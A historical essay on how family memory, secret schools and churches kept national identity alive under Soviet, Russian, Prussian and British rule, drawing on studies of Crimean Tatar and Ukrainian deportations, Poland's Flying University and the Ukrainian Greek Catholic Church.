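Antonina Golovina was eight when the authorities exiled her family to Siberia as kulaks, the Soviet term for supposedly rich peasants. At eighteen she decided to hide this. She joined the Communist Party, and she lived with each of her two husbands for over twenty years without telling him. Both men, it turned out, also came from families of "enemies of the people". She told them only when censorship eased under Mikhail Gorbachev, and told her daughter a few years after that.

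Deportation and arrest could also separate children from the people who might have told them their family's history. Angelina and Nelly Bushueva were one and three when the NKVD took their father in 1937. Their mother was sent to a labour camp nine months later, and the girls were sent to different orphanages. The sisters later rejoined their mother, but she would not tell them about the camp. They learned only in 1991 that their father had been shot in January 1938.

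Some children picked up their parents' fear without the facts behind it. A boy whose father was arrested in 1938 could not remember anyone telling him to keep quiet, but he knew that he must. In an interview quoted by The New York Review of Books, a Bolshevik official's daughter did recall adults warning that "the walls have ears". Such a warning teaches a child to distrust the state but doesn't explain what the state has done. Relatives often told a harmless lie instead. Many children heard that an arrested parent had gone on a business trip, according to a Times Higher Education review of *Silence Was Salvation*, Cathy Frierson's interviews with ten child survivors.

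Even a child who learned the facts might not blame the state. Leonid Saltykov's father, a priest, was shot in 1938. Saltykov learned of the execution in 1962 but kept a picture of Stalin on his desk until he retired. Figes attributed this to nostalgia. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, reviewing Figes's book in the London Review of Books, thought that Figes and the interviewer had failed to listen. He also accused the interviewer of occasional hectoring, which Memorial's researchers denied after checking the tapes. Siegelbaum thought Saltykov was proud of his working life and did not see himself as a victim.

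Unlike the Poles and Estonians, most of these families did not belong to a conquered nation, and the book has little on the Soviet Union's minorities. A Polish widow could see her husband's death as an attack on Poland, and she had a church and a large exile community that agreed with her. Golovina had no community that honoured kulaks. Her case shows how thoroughly fear can silence a parent, but parents from a conquered nation may have had more reason to risk speaking.

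### Measuring the effect on grandchildren

In 1944, Soviet forces deported around 200,000 Crimean Tatars, a Muslim people from a peninsula on the Black Sea, to Central Asia and other regions. Estimates of the share who died of hunger and disease within three years range from 27% to 46%. The survivors could not return until 1989.

For *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*, Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed about 1,000 Crimean Tatars from 300 families in 2014, interviewing survivors of the deportation, their children and their grandchildren. Practically the whole people had been deported, so Lupu and Peisakhin could not compare deported families with others. Instead, they compared families by how much they had suffered, judging by the deaths of relatives during the deportation and its aftermath. Grandchildren of those who had suffered more identified more strongly as Crimean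 Tatars. They were also more hostile to Russia, more supportive of the Crimean Tatar leadership and more active in politics, but no more inclined to religious radicalism.

The comparison is fairly good evidence of cause and effect. The state deported people for being Crimean Tatars, whatever their politics, and luck partly determined who then died of typhus or hunger. But larger or poorer families may have lost more people and also differed in other ways. The measure relies on elderly survivors' memories from 70 years earlier, and those with the strongest feelings may have recalled more deaths. The survey took place in Crimea, so it missed families that had never returned from exile. A national movement also helped keep the memory alive by campaigning for decades for the right to go home.

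In *The Political Legacy of Violence*, Rozenas, Schutte and Zhukov (2017) studied whole communities in western Ukraine to learn whether those hit hardest by Soviet deportations were less likely to vote for pro-Russian parties between 2004 and 2014. Soviet forces deported more than 250,000 people from the region in the 1940s and early 1950s to defeat a nationalist uprising. Officially they took only the families of suspected rebels, but sometimes they emptied an entire village, or took another family when they could not find the one on the list. A simple comparison can't show whether the deportations changed how people voted, because Soviet forces deported more people from places that were already hostile to Moscow.

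They tried two ways around the problem. One used the railways, which had existed for decades and made it easier to deport people from nearby districts. If being near a railway affects today's votes only through the deportations, comparing votes in near and far districts measures the deportations' effect. By this method, about 290 more deportees in a district lowered the pro-Russian margin in the 2012 election by about 6 percentage points. The effect was close to zero in the 2004 presidential election, and the estimate for the 2014 one was too uncertain to show whether there was an effect. The railways were also a weak predictor of deportation. In six of the seven elections, the usual test of strength fell below 10, the level economists commonly look for.

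The other method compared polling stations within ten kilometres of a border between a district with many deportations and one with few. Soviet officials had drawn these borders only a few years before, so villages on the two sides should have been much alike. The number of people the police deported depended partly on how zealous the local party boss was. They deported 611 people from Volodymyrets district, for instance, and 32 from neighbouring Morochne, a district of similar size. The estimated effect was again negative and about as large as in the railway comparison. But Rozenas and colleagues acknowledge that a zealous boss may also have seized more property or made himself hated in other ways.

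This makes the Ukrainian study more careful about cause, but the study provides little evidence about families. It measures votes by place, so the memory could have come from neighbours or a village monument as easily as from parents. All the elections also took place after 1991, when Ukrainians could discuss the deportations openly.

Memory of violence can also make people obedient. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (2019), Rozenas and Zhukov studied the famine of 1932–1934, in which Stalin's farm policy starved more than three million people in Ukraine. Over the next eight decades, the places that suffered most behaved more loyally towards Moscow when it could credibly threaten to punish them, and showed more opposition when the threat eased. In *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression* (2018), Zhukov and Roya Talibova found that places in both Russia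 and Ukraine with more arrests under Stalin now have lower voter turnout. The Crimean Tatar grandchildren, by contrast, took more part in politics, perhaps because the Crimean Tatars had leaders of their own to support.

### How long family memory lasts

None of these studies isolates a family memory that had no outside support, so we don't know how long one would last. The Soviet Union ruled Estonia for about half a century and lied about Katyn for about as long. Someone who was twenty in 1940 was 71 when Estonia regained independence, and could still tell a grandchild what had happened.

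In Russia, much of the knowledge nearly disappeared. Overy (2007) notes in *Silence and suffering* that the main group of people interviewed for *The Whisperers* averaged 80 years old, and some died before the book was finished. The Bushueva sisters' mother died a year after her daughters learned of their father's execution. If the Soviet Union had lasted another twenty years, Golovina's daughter might never have heard about Siberia.

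In principle, two people can carry a story for more than a century. Someone who lives through an event at the age of ten can describe it sixty years later to a ten-year-old grandchild, who may still be repeating it 120 years after the event, even if the parent in between was too frightened to tell it. But the chain breaks if either of them stays silent or dies early, and a grandchild with no documents can't check the story or defend it against a confident teacher. Judging roughly from these cases, detailed accounts probably fade within a lifetime or two, while a family's dislike of a government can outlast the reasons for it.

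The memories that families passed on did not always support a claim to self-rule. Half a century after serfdom ended, some Polish peasants feared that a restored Poland would bring it back, a fear they had learned at home. By 1918 no living Pole could remember the state that had disappeared in 1795, so parents who wanted their children to know about it had to rely on what they had read or learned from others.

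## Secret schools in partitioned Poland and Lithuania

Some Polish parents had learned about the old state in illegal classes, which Poles and Lithuanians under Russian rule organized from the 1860s onwards. Unlike a frightened family, a secret school could bring children together with others who spoke their language, and sometimes with a teacher who knew more history than their parents.

### What the official schools forbade

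After putting down the Polish rising of 1863, the Russian government tried to make Russian the language of education in the Kingdom of Poland, the territory around Warsaw. Bartkowski dates the first orders to 1866, but village schools kept teaching in Polish for longer. In *Tajne nauczanie w Królestwie Polskim w świetle dokumentów władz rosyjskich*, Miąso (1990) uses Russian police files to trace illegal teaching there. He finds that elementary schools taught in Polish after the rising, shifted towards Russian in the later 1870s and switched completely only in 1885. After that, teachers could use Polish only for religion and for two hours of Polish lessons a week.

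Most children escaped these lessons because there weren't enough schools. In 1904 the Kingdom had 1.7 million children aged 8 to 14, and fewer than one in five were in an official elementary school. The share who attended at some point must have been higher, since the usual course lasted only three years and ran only in winter in villages.

The rules in Lithuania were stricter. The government banned private schools there in December 1862, brought in Russian or Orthodox teachers, and allowed written Lithuanian only in Cyrillic letters, in schools and in print.

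Prussia also switched its elementary schools to German in stages. In 1871 about 110,000 people signed a petition against its school plans. By 1901 German was replacing Polish in religion lessons too.

### Organic work

After the rising failed, many educated Poles gave up on armed revolt for the time being. Writers known as positivists compared the nation to a living organism, which has to be healthy before it can do anything else. They called for organic work, the slow building of Polish institutions. Other Poles saw this as accommodation with the foreign ruler, or even a betrayal of those who had died in the risings.

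Some rulers forced more of the work into secrecy than others. Austria let Poles in Galicia run most of their institutions legally, including two universities that taught in Polish, but it controlled the school curriculum and banned maps of the old Polish state. The People's School Society, founded in 1891, openly set up libraries, village schools and teachers' colleges. By 1913 it had more than 300 branches and 42,000 members.

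The career of the literary historian Piotr Chmielowski shows the contrast. He turned down a chair at Warsaw University because he would have had to lecture in Russian. The authorities forced him out of the Kingdom in 1898, and five years later he became a professor in Lwów, in Galicia.

Prussian Poland was somewhere in between, since Poles there could form associations, but officials harassed these groups and sometimes closed them down. In 1872 activists founded a society for peasant education, which set up nearly 120 libraries before the government dissolved it. They started again in 1880 with the Society for Folk Reading Rooms, which they designed to comply with German law. According to Bartkowski, within three years it had almost 400 rural and 85 urban libraries with 79,000 books, or about 160 per library. Many villages would have had little else to read in Polish. By 1890 the society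 had helped set up almost 1,000 libraries.

### Inside the Flying University

Women could not attend Warsaw's university, and the men who did had to study in Russian. In the early 1880s, students in the city began meeting in small groups to study what the official schools left out. Some of the men taught groups of women. By about 1885 the women had taken over the organization and turned their groups into a system of higher courses, with Jadwiga Szczawińska as its main organizer. People called it the Flying University because classes moved from one private home to another.

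*The Clandestine Educational and Self-Education Movement in Warsaw* (Święćkowska, 2024) describes a loose network of groups with no strict hierarchy. Each group, usually of 10 to 20 people, elected a representative to contact a lecturer and arrange the time and place. An arrested student could therefore give away only part of the network. In 1896 the police questioned two sisters who had attended for three years. The sisters named three of their lecturers and two women who enrolled students, but did not know who taught psychology or natural science. The police had found them through a letter in which one sister warned the other that everyone involved would go to prison if the lectures became known, and asked her to destroy the letter.

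The full course took five to six years, at 8 to 11 hours a week, but students could take single subjects. Polish history and literature were the most popular. A programme that the police obtained in 1893 listed three faculties: one for social sciences, one for history and languages, and one for mathematics and natural science. Miąso thinks the first two taught at university level, but is less sure about the third, where a lawyer taught mathematics.

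Students paid 2 roubles to enrol and then 2 to 4 roubles a month for each subject. Two subjects could cost almost as much as an elementary school teacher earned, so most students came from professional or landowning families. The fees were the main income for many scholars shut out of the official university, and the courses needed no donors.

Some of the secrecy was amateurish. The programme gave its prices in Austrian guilders to suggest that the courses took place in Kraków, and the police saw through this at once. In January 1894 they arrested Szczawińska and her husband, the educator Jan Władysław Dawid, and held them for a week, but deliberately asked nothing about the university. They arrested Chmielowski in 1896 but released him after he said that he was giving private lessons, which a qualified teacher was allowed to do, in groups so that poorer students could afford them.

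Prosecutors never took the university to court. Ludwik Krzywicki, a sociologist who taught there, thought the police had more important things to do. The university's twenty-year survival is therefore weak evidence that secret teaching can withstand a government determined to stop it.

The students also needed books, and Warsaw had no independent public library. In November 1890, Szczawińska and others opened a reading room that was officially a business. They advertised it in the newspapers and charged 7 kopecks a visit. The registered owner was probably Stanisława Maria Dowgiałło, a Flying University student who spent her days training in pharmacy. A second reading room opened in 1893, and the two merged around 1898.

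Estimates of how many people attended the Flying University conflict. Święćkowska gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 women, while others put the total at about 5,000 people, including men. Bartkowski says more than 5,000 people attended in the 1880s alone, which is hard to reconcile with an 1893 police report of 180 to 200 students. If the university typically had 200 students over twenty years, it could have taught 2,000 women for two years each. Reaching 5,000 would require an average stay of under ten months or much higher enrollment later. The university grew in the 1890s, and more men joined, so a total above 2,000 is possible.

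Because the university operated in secret, none of its own records survive. Historians have to rely on memoirs, which participants often wrote decades later, and on police files, which draw on informers and opened letters.

### Village schools

Most secret teaching was far more basic. Peasants in the Kingdom could not get permission for someone without official qualifications to teach a few children, so they arranged the lessons illegally. They turned to retired teachers, church organists, clerks from the local estate or other peasants who could read.

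The fine for a secret school was 22.5 roubles, or two and a half months' pay for an elementary teacher. The policeman who found the school received 5 roubles of it. When the Ministry of Finance stopped these rewards in the early 1880s, the number of schools discovered fell sharply. In 1900 the government raised the penalty to 300 roubles or three months in jail.

Miąso cites a count of 320 secret schools that the police found in three provinces between 1870 and 1904, and believes many more existed. A society led by Cecylia Śniegocka taught children in Warsaw from 1894, and the police never uncovered it. Miąso puts the number of children at about 20,000, whereas Bartkowski gives 2,000. The larger figure may be a total over many years and the smaller one the number at a given time, though neither historian says so.

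Some people used these schools for reasons other than saving the Polish nation. According to a Russian report from Łomża province in 1893, peasants liked them because they were cheap and spared children a long walk to the government school. Jews and Germans in the Kingdom also ran secret schools. In the town of Rejowiec, Szloma Rosenbaum admitted to the police that he had been teaching for six years.

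In Lithuania, a typical secret school had 10 to 15 children and met in a farmhouse for three to six months a year. The teacher, known as a *daraktorius*, was usually a peasant with little schooling. Parents provided food and lodging and paid between half a rouble and one rouble a month for each child. Children learned to read by memorizing syllables, mainly so they could use a prayer book. They often kept some handicraft within reach so they could pretend to be working if the police came. One school met between midnight and eight in the morning.

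The courts gave these teachers some protection. Between 1872 and 1882 the police found 351 secret schools in the two main Lithuanian provinces, Kovno and Vilna, but the authorities punished the organizers of only a quarter of them. Judges often acquitted people for lack of evidence or fined them a rouble or two. New rules in 1892 raised the maximum penalty to 300 roubles or three months in prison and extended it to parents, but most fines were still under 25 roubles.

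By 1906 the police had found 681 schools, many of which taught in Polish or other languages rather than Lithuanian. The historian Vytautas Merkys estimated that there were as many as 4,800 altogether, which would mean the police missed about six in seven.

The 1897 census suggests that illegal teaching worked. In Kovno province, only 8.6% of children of primary-school age attended the official schools it counted, yet about 55% of people aged 10 to 19 said they could read. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a broader count from 1893, which included church schools, found more than three times as many pupils. Even so, they would have made up only nearly 30% of the age group, which suggests that many other children learned to read in secret schools or from their parents.

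Parents probably did much of the teaching that schools did not. Girls were a minority in the official schools and in the secret schools that the police discovered, but young women in Kovno were slightly more likely than young men to be able to read. Many of these women must have learned at home, often from their mothers.

The boycott of Russian schools may also have reduced literacy among the young. People aged 10 to 19 were 11 percentage points less likely to be able to read than people in their twenties. Part of this gap must be due to ten- and eleven-year-olds who were still learning, but one researcher blames Russification and the boycott for the drop.

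### School strikes

Children also resisted inside the official schools. In 1901, parents in Września, a town in Prussian Poland, refused to buy German books for religion lessons. The school bought the books itself, and teachers caned the children for refusing to use them or answer in German. About 1,000 people, mostly women, entered the schoolyard when they heard the screams. A court punished 21 of them with prison sentences and fines. Donations for their families arrived from the rest of Poland, western Europe and the United States.

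A much larger strike against religion lessons in German began in October 1906. Bartkowski reports that 93,000 children from more than 1,600 schools eventually took part, and that close to 90% came from the families of peasants and farm workers. Schools demanded proof that parents approved, so Polish newspapers printed sample notes for parents to copy. The authorities expelled some pupils, withheld diplomas from many and took custody away from some parents. By late spring 1907 the strike was dying out, and the German government had conceded nothing, so the children still had to learn religion in German. Polish newspapers presented the strike as a patriotic duty fulfilled, and new Polish associations followed.

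A smaller boycott won more in Russian Poland, where it was part of the revolution of 1905. In *Rewolucja*, Blobaum (1995) describes how students in Warsaw walked out in late January, during a general strike by industrial workers. They demanded teaching in Polish and, in many schools, an end to discrimination in admissions. By June only 37% of the pupils in 27 state secondary schools were still attending. From this he estimates that about 20,000 students took part, not the 25,000 that Polish newspapers reported.

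Most parents opposed the walkouts at first, but many turned against the government after the authorities expelled large numbers of students, including 1,945 from the Warsaw boys' grammar schools. The boycott was more violent than Bartkowski's history of nonviolent resistance suggests. Strikers beat up classmates who kept going to school and smashed the windows of those classmates' parents. Someone also planted a bomb at a school in Kalisz, but it failed to explode.

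In October 1905 the tsar allowed private schools to teach in Polish, except in Russian language, history and geography. The following March, the government let the basic state elementary schools teach every subject but Russian in Polish. A new organization, the Polish Motherland Schools, had 680 registered schools with about 70,000 pupils by autumn 1906.

Poles lost some of what they had won. The government closed the organization at the end of 1907, and higher education in the Kingdom stopped for several years. Teachers went back underground, and in Lublin province alone the authorities fined 1,214 people for secret teaching between 1908 and 1910. By 1914 state schools were again educating most children, although more than 60% of secondary pupils were in private schools. Blobaum judges that the state schools were no longer the instrument of Russification they had been.

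The historian Szymon Askenazy objected at the time that the boycott was undemocratic, because only wealthy families could pay for private lessons. Many strikers' parents could not afford the new private schools either.

The timing of the students' strikes seems to have mattered more than the number of strikers. More than four times as many children went on strike in Prussian Poland as in Russian Poland, but the strikers there faced a stable government. Russia was losing a war with Japan and had strikes and riots across its empire.

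### Under German occupation and communism

Germany's occupation of Poland from 1939 was far more dangerous for teachers, and people who taught or studied secretly risked a concentration camp or death. The Germans closed the universities and left Poles little beyond elementary and trade schools. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted children in the conquered east to learn to count to 500, write their names and obey Germans, and did not think they needed to read.

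Teachers nevertheless organized lessons in private flats across the country. By common estimates, about 100,000 pupils were in secret secondary classes in 1944 and about 10,000 students were in university courses. The historian Norman Davies, whom Bartkowski quotes, says a million children were taught. Schools often issued certificates on pre-war forms with false dates, and Polish universities accepted them after the war. One participant thought that losing five years' worth of new doctors, engineers and teachers would have been as catastrophic as the destruction of Warsaw.

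The secret schools of the 1940s had an advantage over those of the 1880s because the occupation lasted less than six years and Poland already had thousands of teachers who had trained and worked in Polish schools. Nobody knows how well the system would have worked once those teachers had died or retired.

In communist Poland, schools taught in Polish, but censors kept subjects such as Katyn out of lessons. In 1977 opponents of the government started a new Flying University to teach what the official curriculum left out. Bohdan Cywiński's 1971 book about the people who had defied the tsar had already made them a model for the opposition.

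The new organizers were much more open. Student groups announced when and where each lecture would take place, and between 10 and 150 people squeezed into someone's flat. The organizers held about 120 lectures in the first year. Thugs broke up some meetings and threw Jacek Kuroń, a leading dissident, down the stairs of his own building. The lectures continued until the government imposed martial law in December 1981.

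Some families in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine now use the internet for the same purpose. Their children go to Russian schools and secretly follow Ukrainian lessons online. Unlike a Lithuanian *daraktorius*, the teacher can work from outside the occupied territory, where the police cannot reach them. But the family needs a device, which soldiers can search, and a connection, which the authorities can monitor or cut off.

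### How much the secret schools achieved

The Flying University was certainly too small and too expensive to have saved the Polish nation directly, though Poles often credit secret schools with doing so. But many of its students taught in girls' schools, in private homes or in illegal classes for the poor, so counting students understates the university's influence. To illustrate, 1,500 women teaching 20 children each would have reached 30,000.

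Bartkowski also reports a 1901 Russian government estimate that a third of Poles in the Kingdom had learned to read and write Polish through secret teaching. Officials can only have guessed at the figure, which probably includes people whose parents taught them. If it is even roughly right, lessons in kitchens and barns mattered far more than lectures in Warsaw flats.

The popular story also exaggerates the Russification that the schools faced, which was not constant. Village schools in the Kingdom taught in Polish for years after the 1863 rising, most children were not in an official school at any given time, and Russia gave up much of its language policy in 1905 and 1906. Children who had never had a Russian lesson might have needed a secret school to learn to read, but not to undo the effects of Russian teaching.

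Galicia is the best comparison because its peasants also came to see themselves as Poles, mainly through legal schools, reading rooms and festivals. In Bartkowski's view, this work did more to make them Poles than all the armed risings had. Secrecy was therefore not essential to forming a nation. Secret schools were a more difficult substitute for institutions that Poles elsewhere could run openly, and nobody can say how many peasants in the Kingdom would have become Poles without them.

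Secret teaching left people and institutions that were ready when the rules loosened and when the First World War destroyed the empires. The Flying University became a legal society in 1905 and later a private university in independent Poland. The disguised reading room gave its 3,000 titles to Warsaw's first public library in 1907.

After 1864 the Russian government kept priests out of most elementary schools, so they taught children in church buildings instead, out of the government's sight. By the end of the century, officials had concluded that priests were more dangerous outside the schools than in them.

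## Churches as carriers of nationality under foreign rule

Priests could go on teaching outside the schools because nearly every parish had a church where people already gathered every week, while a secret school had to find a room and invent an excuse for meeting. Clergy also trained their own successors and lived largely on land, fees and gifts, so the teaching did not end when one priest died or a donor lost interest.

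Having purposes apart from politics protects a church. Closing one leaves people without baptisms, weddings and funerals, which may turn even those with no interest in politics against the government, whereas closing a newspaper annoys its readers. Catholics also had the advantage of a pope beyond the ruler's reach, though Jews lasted far longer without such a leader by relying on the synagogue and rabbinic law.

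These things alone do not make a church a carrier of nationality, because its clergy may still preach in the ruler's language or tell people to obey him, and many have done both.

### Ireland

England became Protestant while it was conquering Ireland, but most people in Ireland stayed Catholic. They included many descendants of medieval English settlers, who had long kept apart from the Gaelic Irish. In the seventeenth century, the government gave much of both groups' land to Protestants.

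The Penal Laws, which the Irish parliament passed mostly between 1695 and 1728, turned this religious difference into a legal one. Catholics could not sit in parliament, vote, buy land or keep a school. When a Catholic landowner died, his sons had to divide the estate, but the eldest could inherit all of it if he joined the Protestant Church of Ireland. Parliament also banished the bishops and allowed each parish one registered priest, who could not be replaced. Officials enforced the rules on land and office much more effectively than those on worship, and an inquiry in 1731 still counted more than 1,400 priests. Historians disagree about whether parliament wanted to convert Catholics or only to keep them out of power.

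Catholics regained the vote in 1793 but still could not sit in parliament. Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic barrister, relaunched the Catholic Association in 1823 to win them that right, known as Catholic emancipation. It had no more than 160 members at the start of 1824 (Keyes 2009, *Money and Nationalist Politics in Nineteenth Century Ireland*). That February, O'Connell's committee proposed a "Catholic rent" of a penny a month. The plan, reprinted as *Origin of the "Catholic Rent"*, was to open an account for every parish, appoint three to twelve collectors in each, and post the subscribers' names at or near the chapel. If one million of Ireland's six million Catholics gave a farthing (a quarter of a penny) a week, the rent would raise about £54,000 a year.

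Monthly receipts from the Catholic Rent rose from £31 in May 1824 to £3,241 the following January. According to a contemporary tally on The Peel Web, a history site, three million people paid through 8,000 collectors. At a penny each, £3,241 would represent fewer than 800,000 people, so they can't all have paid every month. An account book for that winter lists only about 51 contributors in the parish of Louth, according to Louth County Council's *Catholic Rents and Louth Confraternity Accounts*.

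The priest introduced the scheme to his parish, but better-off lay Catholics did most of the organizing. Keyes quotes Bishop James Doyle as saying that priests did not want to be collectors because they feared seeming too prominent in public affairs. People expected help in return for their pennies, and they wrote to Dublin about tithes, biased magistrates and landlords. The Association paid lawyers to take up some of their cases.

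In 1826, Catholic tenants in Waterford and several other counties voted against their landlords' candidates. The Association spent £3,361 that year, more than half of what the revived rent raised, supporting tenants whose landlords had punished them. O'Connell won a seat himself in 1828, and the government conceded emancipation in 1829. But it also raised the property qualification for voting in Irish counties from 40 shillings to £10, which took the vote from most of the tenants who had defied their landlords.

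The parish network also limited the movement to parishioners. Ulster, the most Protestant province, supplied only 11% of the first year's rent. O'Connell welcomed liberal Protestants, but he also told lurid stories about the violence of the Protestant Orange Order. Keyes argues that the rent helped to define the Irish nation as Catholic. When most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922, six northern counties that together had a Protestant majority stayed.

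Keyes suspects that richer Catholics would have joined the British establishment if the government had granted emancipation soon after the union of 1801. In that case, the Church might have had much less to do with Irish nationalism.

### Bismarck and the Polish clergy

Mieczysław Ledóchowski, archbishop of Gniezno and Poznań from 1866, had no great interest in Polish nationalism. He was on friendly terms with the king of Prussia, according to New Advent, a Catholic reference site, and in 1870 the pope sent him to ask for Prussian help in recovering the papal territories. In 1872 Ledóchowski barred his clergy from the new society for peasant education because it would not restrict its libraries to books he had approved. Hagen (1972), in *National Solidarity and Organic Work in Prussian Poland, 1815-1914*, explains that this effectively closed most towns and villages to the society, because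 the society also lost the schoolteachers. The government had ordered teachers to stay out of Polish societies and could dismiss those who disobeyed.

Bismarck then attacked the Church and the Polish language together. The Kulturkampf ("culture struggle") was a campaign against Catholic influence throughout Germany. Matusik's *The Grand Duchy of Poznań* describes a law that punished priests for sermons the authorities considered hostile, and the May Laws of 1873, which let the state supervise priests' training and gave it the final say over their posts. From Easter 1873, the government also required religious instruction in the province of Poznań to be in German.

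Ledóchowski resisted and went to prison in February 1874. Two years later the government expelled him from Prussia. Priests ran the archdiocese in secret and held illegal services, for which many were also imprisoned. The Poznań seminary stayed closed for more than a decade.

German Catholics in the Rhineland fought the same laws, but this did not weaken their German identity. In Poznań, however, a peasant who wanted his child to learn the catechism in Polish was defending both the Church and the language, which is also why the later school strikes began over Polish prayers. Hagen finds that the Kulturkampf turned the Church's cause into a national one and brought its conservative supporters closer to the secular nationalists. In 1878 the education society gave half the places in its leadership to the Church's party, and priests began to promote its libraries. By 1914 the society supported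 1,662 libraries, and priests chaired 33 of its 45 committees in the province.

Priests also helped to run a network of Polish savings banks, whose membership grew from 8,715 in 1874 to 129,448 in 1914. From 1873 onwards, its head was always a priest. The best known of these men, Piotr Wawrzyniak, was a smallholder's son. In his first parish he ran the local bank and a society for tradesmen, chaired a farmers' circle, founded a library and helped to lead the choir. But priests did not run the banks alone, as about two thirds of the overseers were farmers.

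By the mid-1880s, Bismarck was abandoning most of the Kulturkampf. The campaign had led the clergy to cooperate with Polish nationalists, which Ledóchowski had refused to allow in 1872.

### The Church under Polish communism

After 1945, Poland's government used Polish, so the Church no longer needed to defend the language. It could still offer a different account of Polish history from the government's and a place to meet outside the Communist Party's control.

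In 1953 Poland's communist government claimed the right to approve all church appointments. The bishops refused, and the police interned their leader, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, for three years. Władysław Gomułka, who took over the Party during the unrest of 1956, released him because he needed the Church's help to calm the country. From then on, the Church kept its parishes, its seminaries and a university in Lublin, although officials could still object to appointments and refuse permits for new buildings.

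In 1966 Poland's Catholic Church celebrated a thousand years since the baptism of the country's first ruler, while the Communist Party held a rival celebration of a thousand years of the Polish state, with parades and a school-building programme. To prepare for the anniversary, the Church had been sending a copy of the Black Madonna, Poland's most revered icon, from parish to parish since 1957. The police eventually took the copy back to its monastery and stopped it from leaving, so the parishes welcomed the empty frame instead.

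Karol Wojtyła, the archbishop of Kraków, became Pope John Paul II in 1978. The Polish government had refused to let Pope Paul VI visit, but it found a Polish pope harder to refuse, and John Paul II spent nine days in the country in June 1979. By common estimates, about ten million people saw him, more than a quarter of the population. Church volunteers kept order, and state television avoided showing the size of the crowds. Fourteen months later, a wave of strikes produced Solidarity, the first independent trade union in the Soviet bloc. The strikes began over meat prices, so the visit can't be the whole explanation, but people had seen from it how many others felt as they did and that they could organize a huge gathering without the Party.

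As archbishop, Wojtyła had let organizers of the new Flying University use church premises in Kraków. After the government imposed martial law in 1981, many parishes put on lectures, exhibitions and plays, some with actors who were boycotting state television. The police were more reluctant to raid a church than a flat, but the clergy were still in danger. In 1984, security officers kidnapped and murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a Warsaw priest whose monthly Masses for Poland drew thousands.

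The security service also recruited priests, often by blackmailing them or offering them passports. Historians commonly estimate that 10 to 15% of priests informed at some point, though the files do not always show whether a priest told the police anything useful. In 2007, Stanisław Wielgus resigned as archbishop of Warsaw on the day he was to be installed, after newspapers published evidence of his contacts with the service.

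### When popes and bishops sided with the ruler

Even a pope whom a ruler can't arrest may want something from that ruler. In 1832, after Russia crushed the Polish uprising that began in 1830, Pope Gregory XVI condemned the rebels and told Poland's bishops to preach obedience to the tsar. He feared revolution everywhere, including in his own territories, and hoped Russia would treat Catholics better in return.

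Rome was also prepared to let the British government veto the appointment of Irish bishops. The bishops had accepted this in 1799, along with state salaries for the clergy, but they later turned against it, as did O'Connell and most politically active Catholics. Keyes notes that their opposition put them at odds with the pope as well as Britain. Without state salaries, the clergy depended on their parishioners' money, which gave them good reason to stay on the parishioners' side.

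In 1886, while making peace with Bismarck, Rome accepted a German, Julius Dinder, as Ledóchowski's successor. Poles had to wait until 1891 for a Polish archbishop, Florian Stablewski. Witold Matwiejczyk writes that they saw his appointment as a symbolic recovery of the region's capital from the Germans.

Irish bishops generally opposed the Fenians, a secret society that tried to set up an Irish republic by force. One bishop said in 1867 that hell was not hot enough for the movement's leaders, and the pope condemned the Fenians by name in 1870. Many Catholics joined anyway, and some priests sympathized. When Britain executed three Fenians in November 1867 for killing a policeman during a rescue, priests across Ireland said Masses for them. Priests could mourn the men without endorsing their cause, so the Church helped keep alive the memory of a movement its bishops had condemned.

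### Abolishing a church

The Soviet government went much further than Bismarck and abolished a national church, the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church. Founded in 1596, the church allows married priests and holds services like those of the Orthodox but accepts the pope's authority. In 1939 it had 2,387 parishes and 3.6 million members, nearly all in western Ukraine, according to the church's *Pseudo-council and liquidation 1946*. Its support for anti-Soviet groups under German occupation made it easy for Moscow to accuse it of treason after the war, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine.

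The police arrested the bishops in April 1945. They then worked with Havryil Kostelnyk, a priest who had long criticized the Vatican, to persuade or frighten other priests into joining the Russian Orthodox Church. In March 1946 a council in Lviv declared the two churches reunited, although none of the Church's own bishops took part.

A minority of priests refused. Many of them went to labour camps, and those who returned held services in homes and forests, often at night. By day they worked as watchmen or stokers, and one, who became the underground Church's leader, worked on an ambulance. Bishops secretly ordained new priests, but not enough. In one province in 1977, Soviet officials knew of 49 underground priests, 40 of whom were over 60.

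Most parishes instead became Orthodox on paper. Natalia Shlikhta, in *"Ukrainian" as "Non-Orthodox"*, argues that this too was a way of surviving. She cites official figures of 1,296 priests and 3,289 parishes that formally converted, and describes them as a "Church within the Church" that kept its own carols, holidays and Ukrainian identity. In 1948, one parish agreed to take a priest from the new Orthodox archbishop on condition that he was clean-shaven, as its own priests were. Other parishes refused to hand over the keys or stayed away from the new priests' services.

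Shlikhta relies partly on interviews recorded after the Church had become legal again, when few people would have wanted to admit converting willingly. But Soviet officials and Orthodox inspectors were still complaining decades after the conversions that these parishes were not properly Orthodox, which makes the interviews more credible. Priests who converted and those who refused also helped each other, despite some bitterness. Kostelnyk remarked in 1947 that the authorities made concessions to the converted priests only because others were still holding out.

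Open-air services of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church grew from small groups to thousands of people in 1988 and 1989, according to the church's *Revival of the Church 1989*. On 29 October 1989, a priest at an Orthodox church in Lviv prayed for the pope instead of the patriarch of Moscow and announced that his parish was joining the Greek Catholics. Many others followed, according to *The Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church* by the religious news service RISU. The government began to register Greek Catholic parishes that December.

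Russia had tried this before with more success. In 1839 the tsar merged about 1.5 million Greek Catholics in Lithuania and Belarus into the Orthodox Church, and in 1875 his successor did the same in the Chełm region of the Kingdom of Poland. When Russia allowed people to leave Orthodoxy in 1905, roughly 170,000 people from the Chełm region and its surroundings became Roman Catholics, but most families that had changed churches in 1839 remained Orthodox. The Chełm families had more Polish neighbours, which must have helped. They had also waited 30 years rather than 66, so many could remember their old church. The ban in Soviet Ukraine lasted 43 years. Had it lasted another 20 or 30, more families in western Ukraine might well have stayed Orthodox, as most did in Belarus.

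### When a church carries nationality

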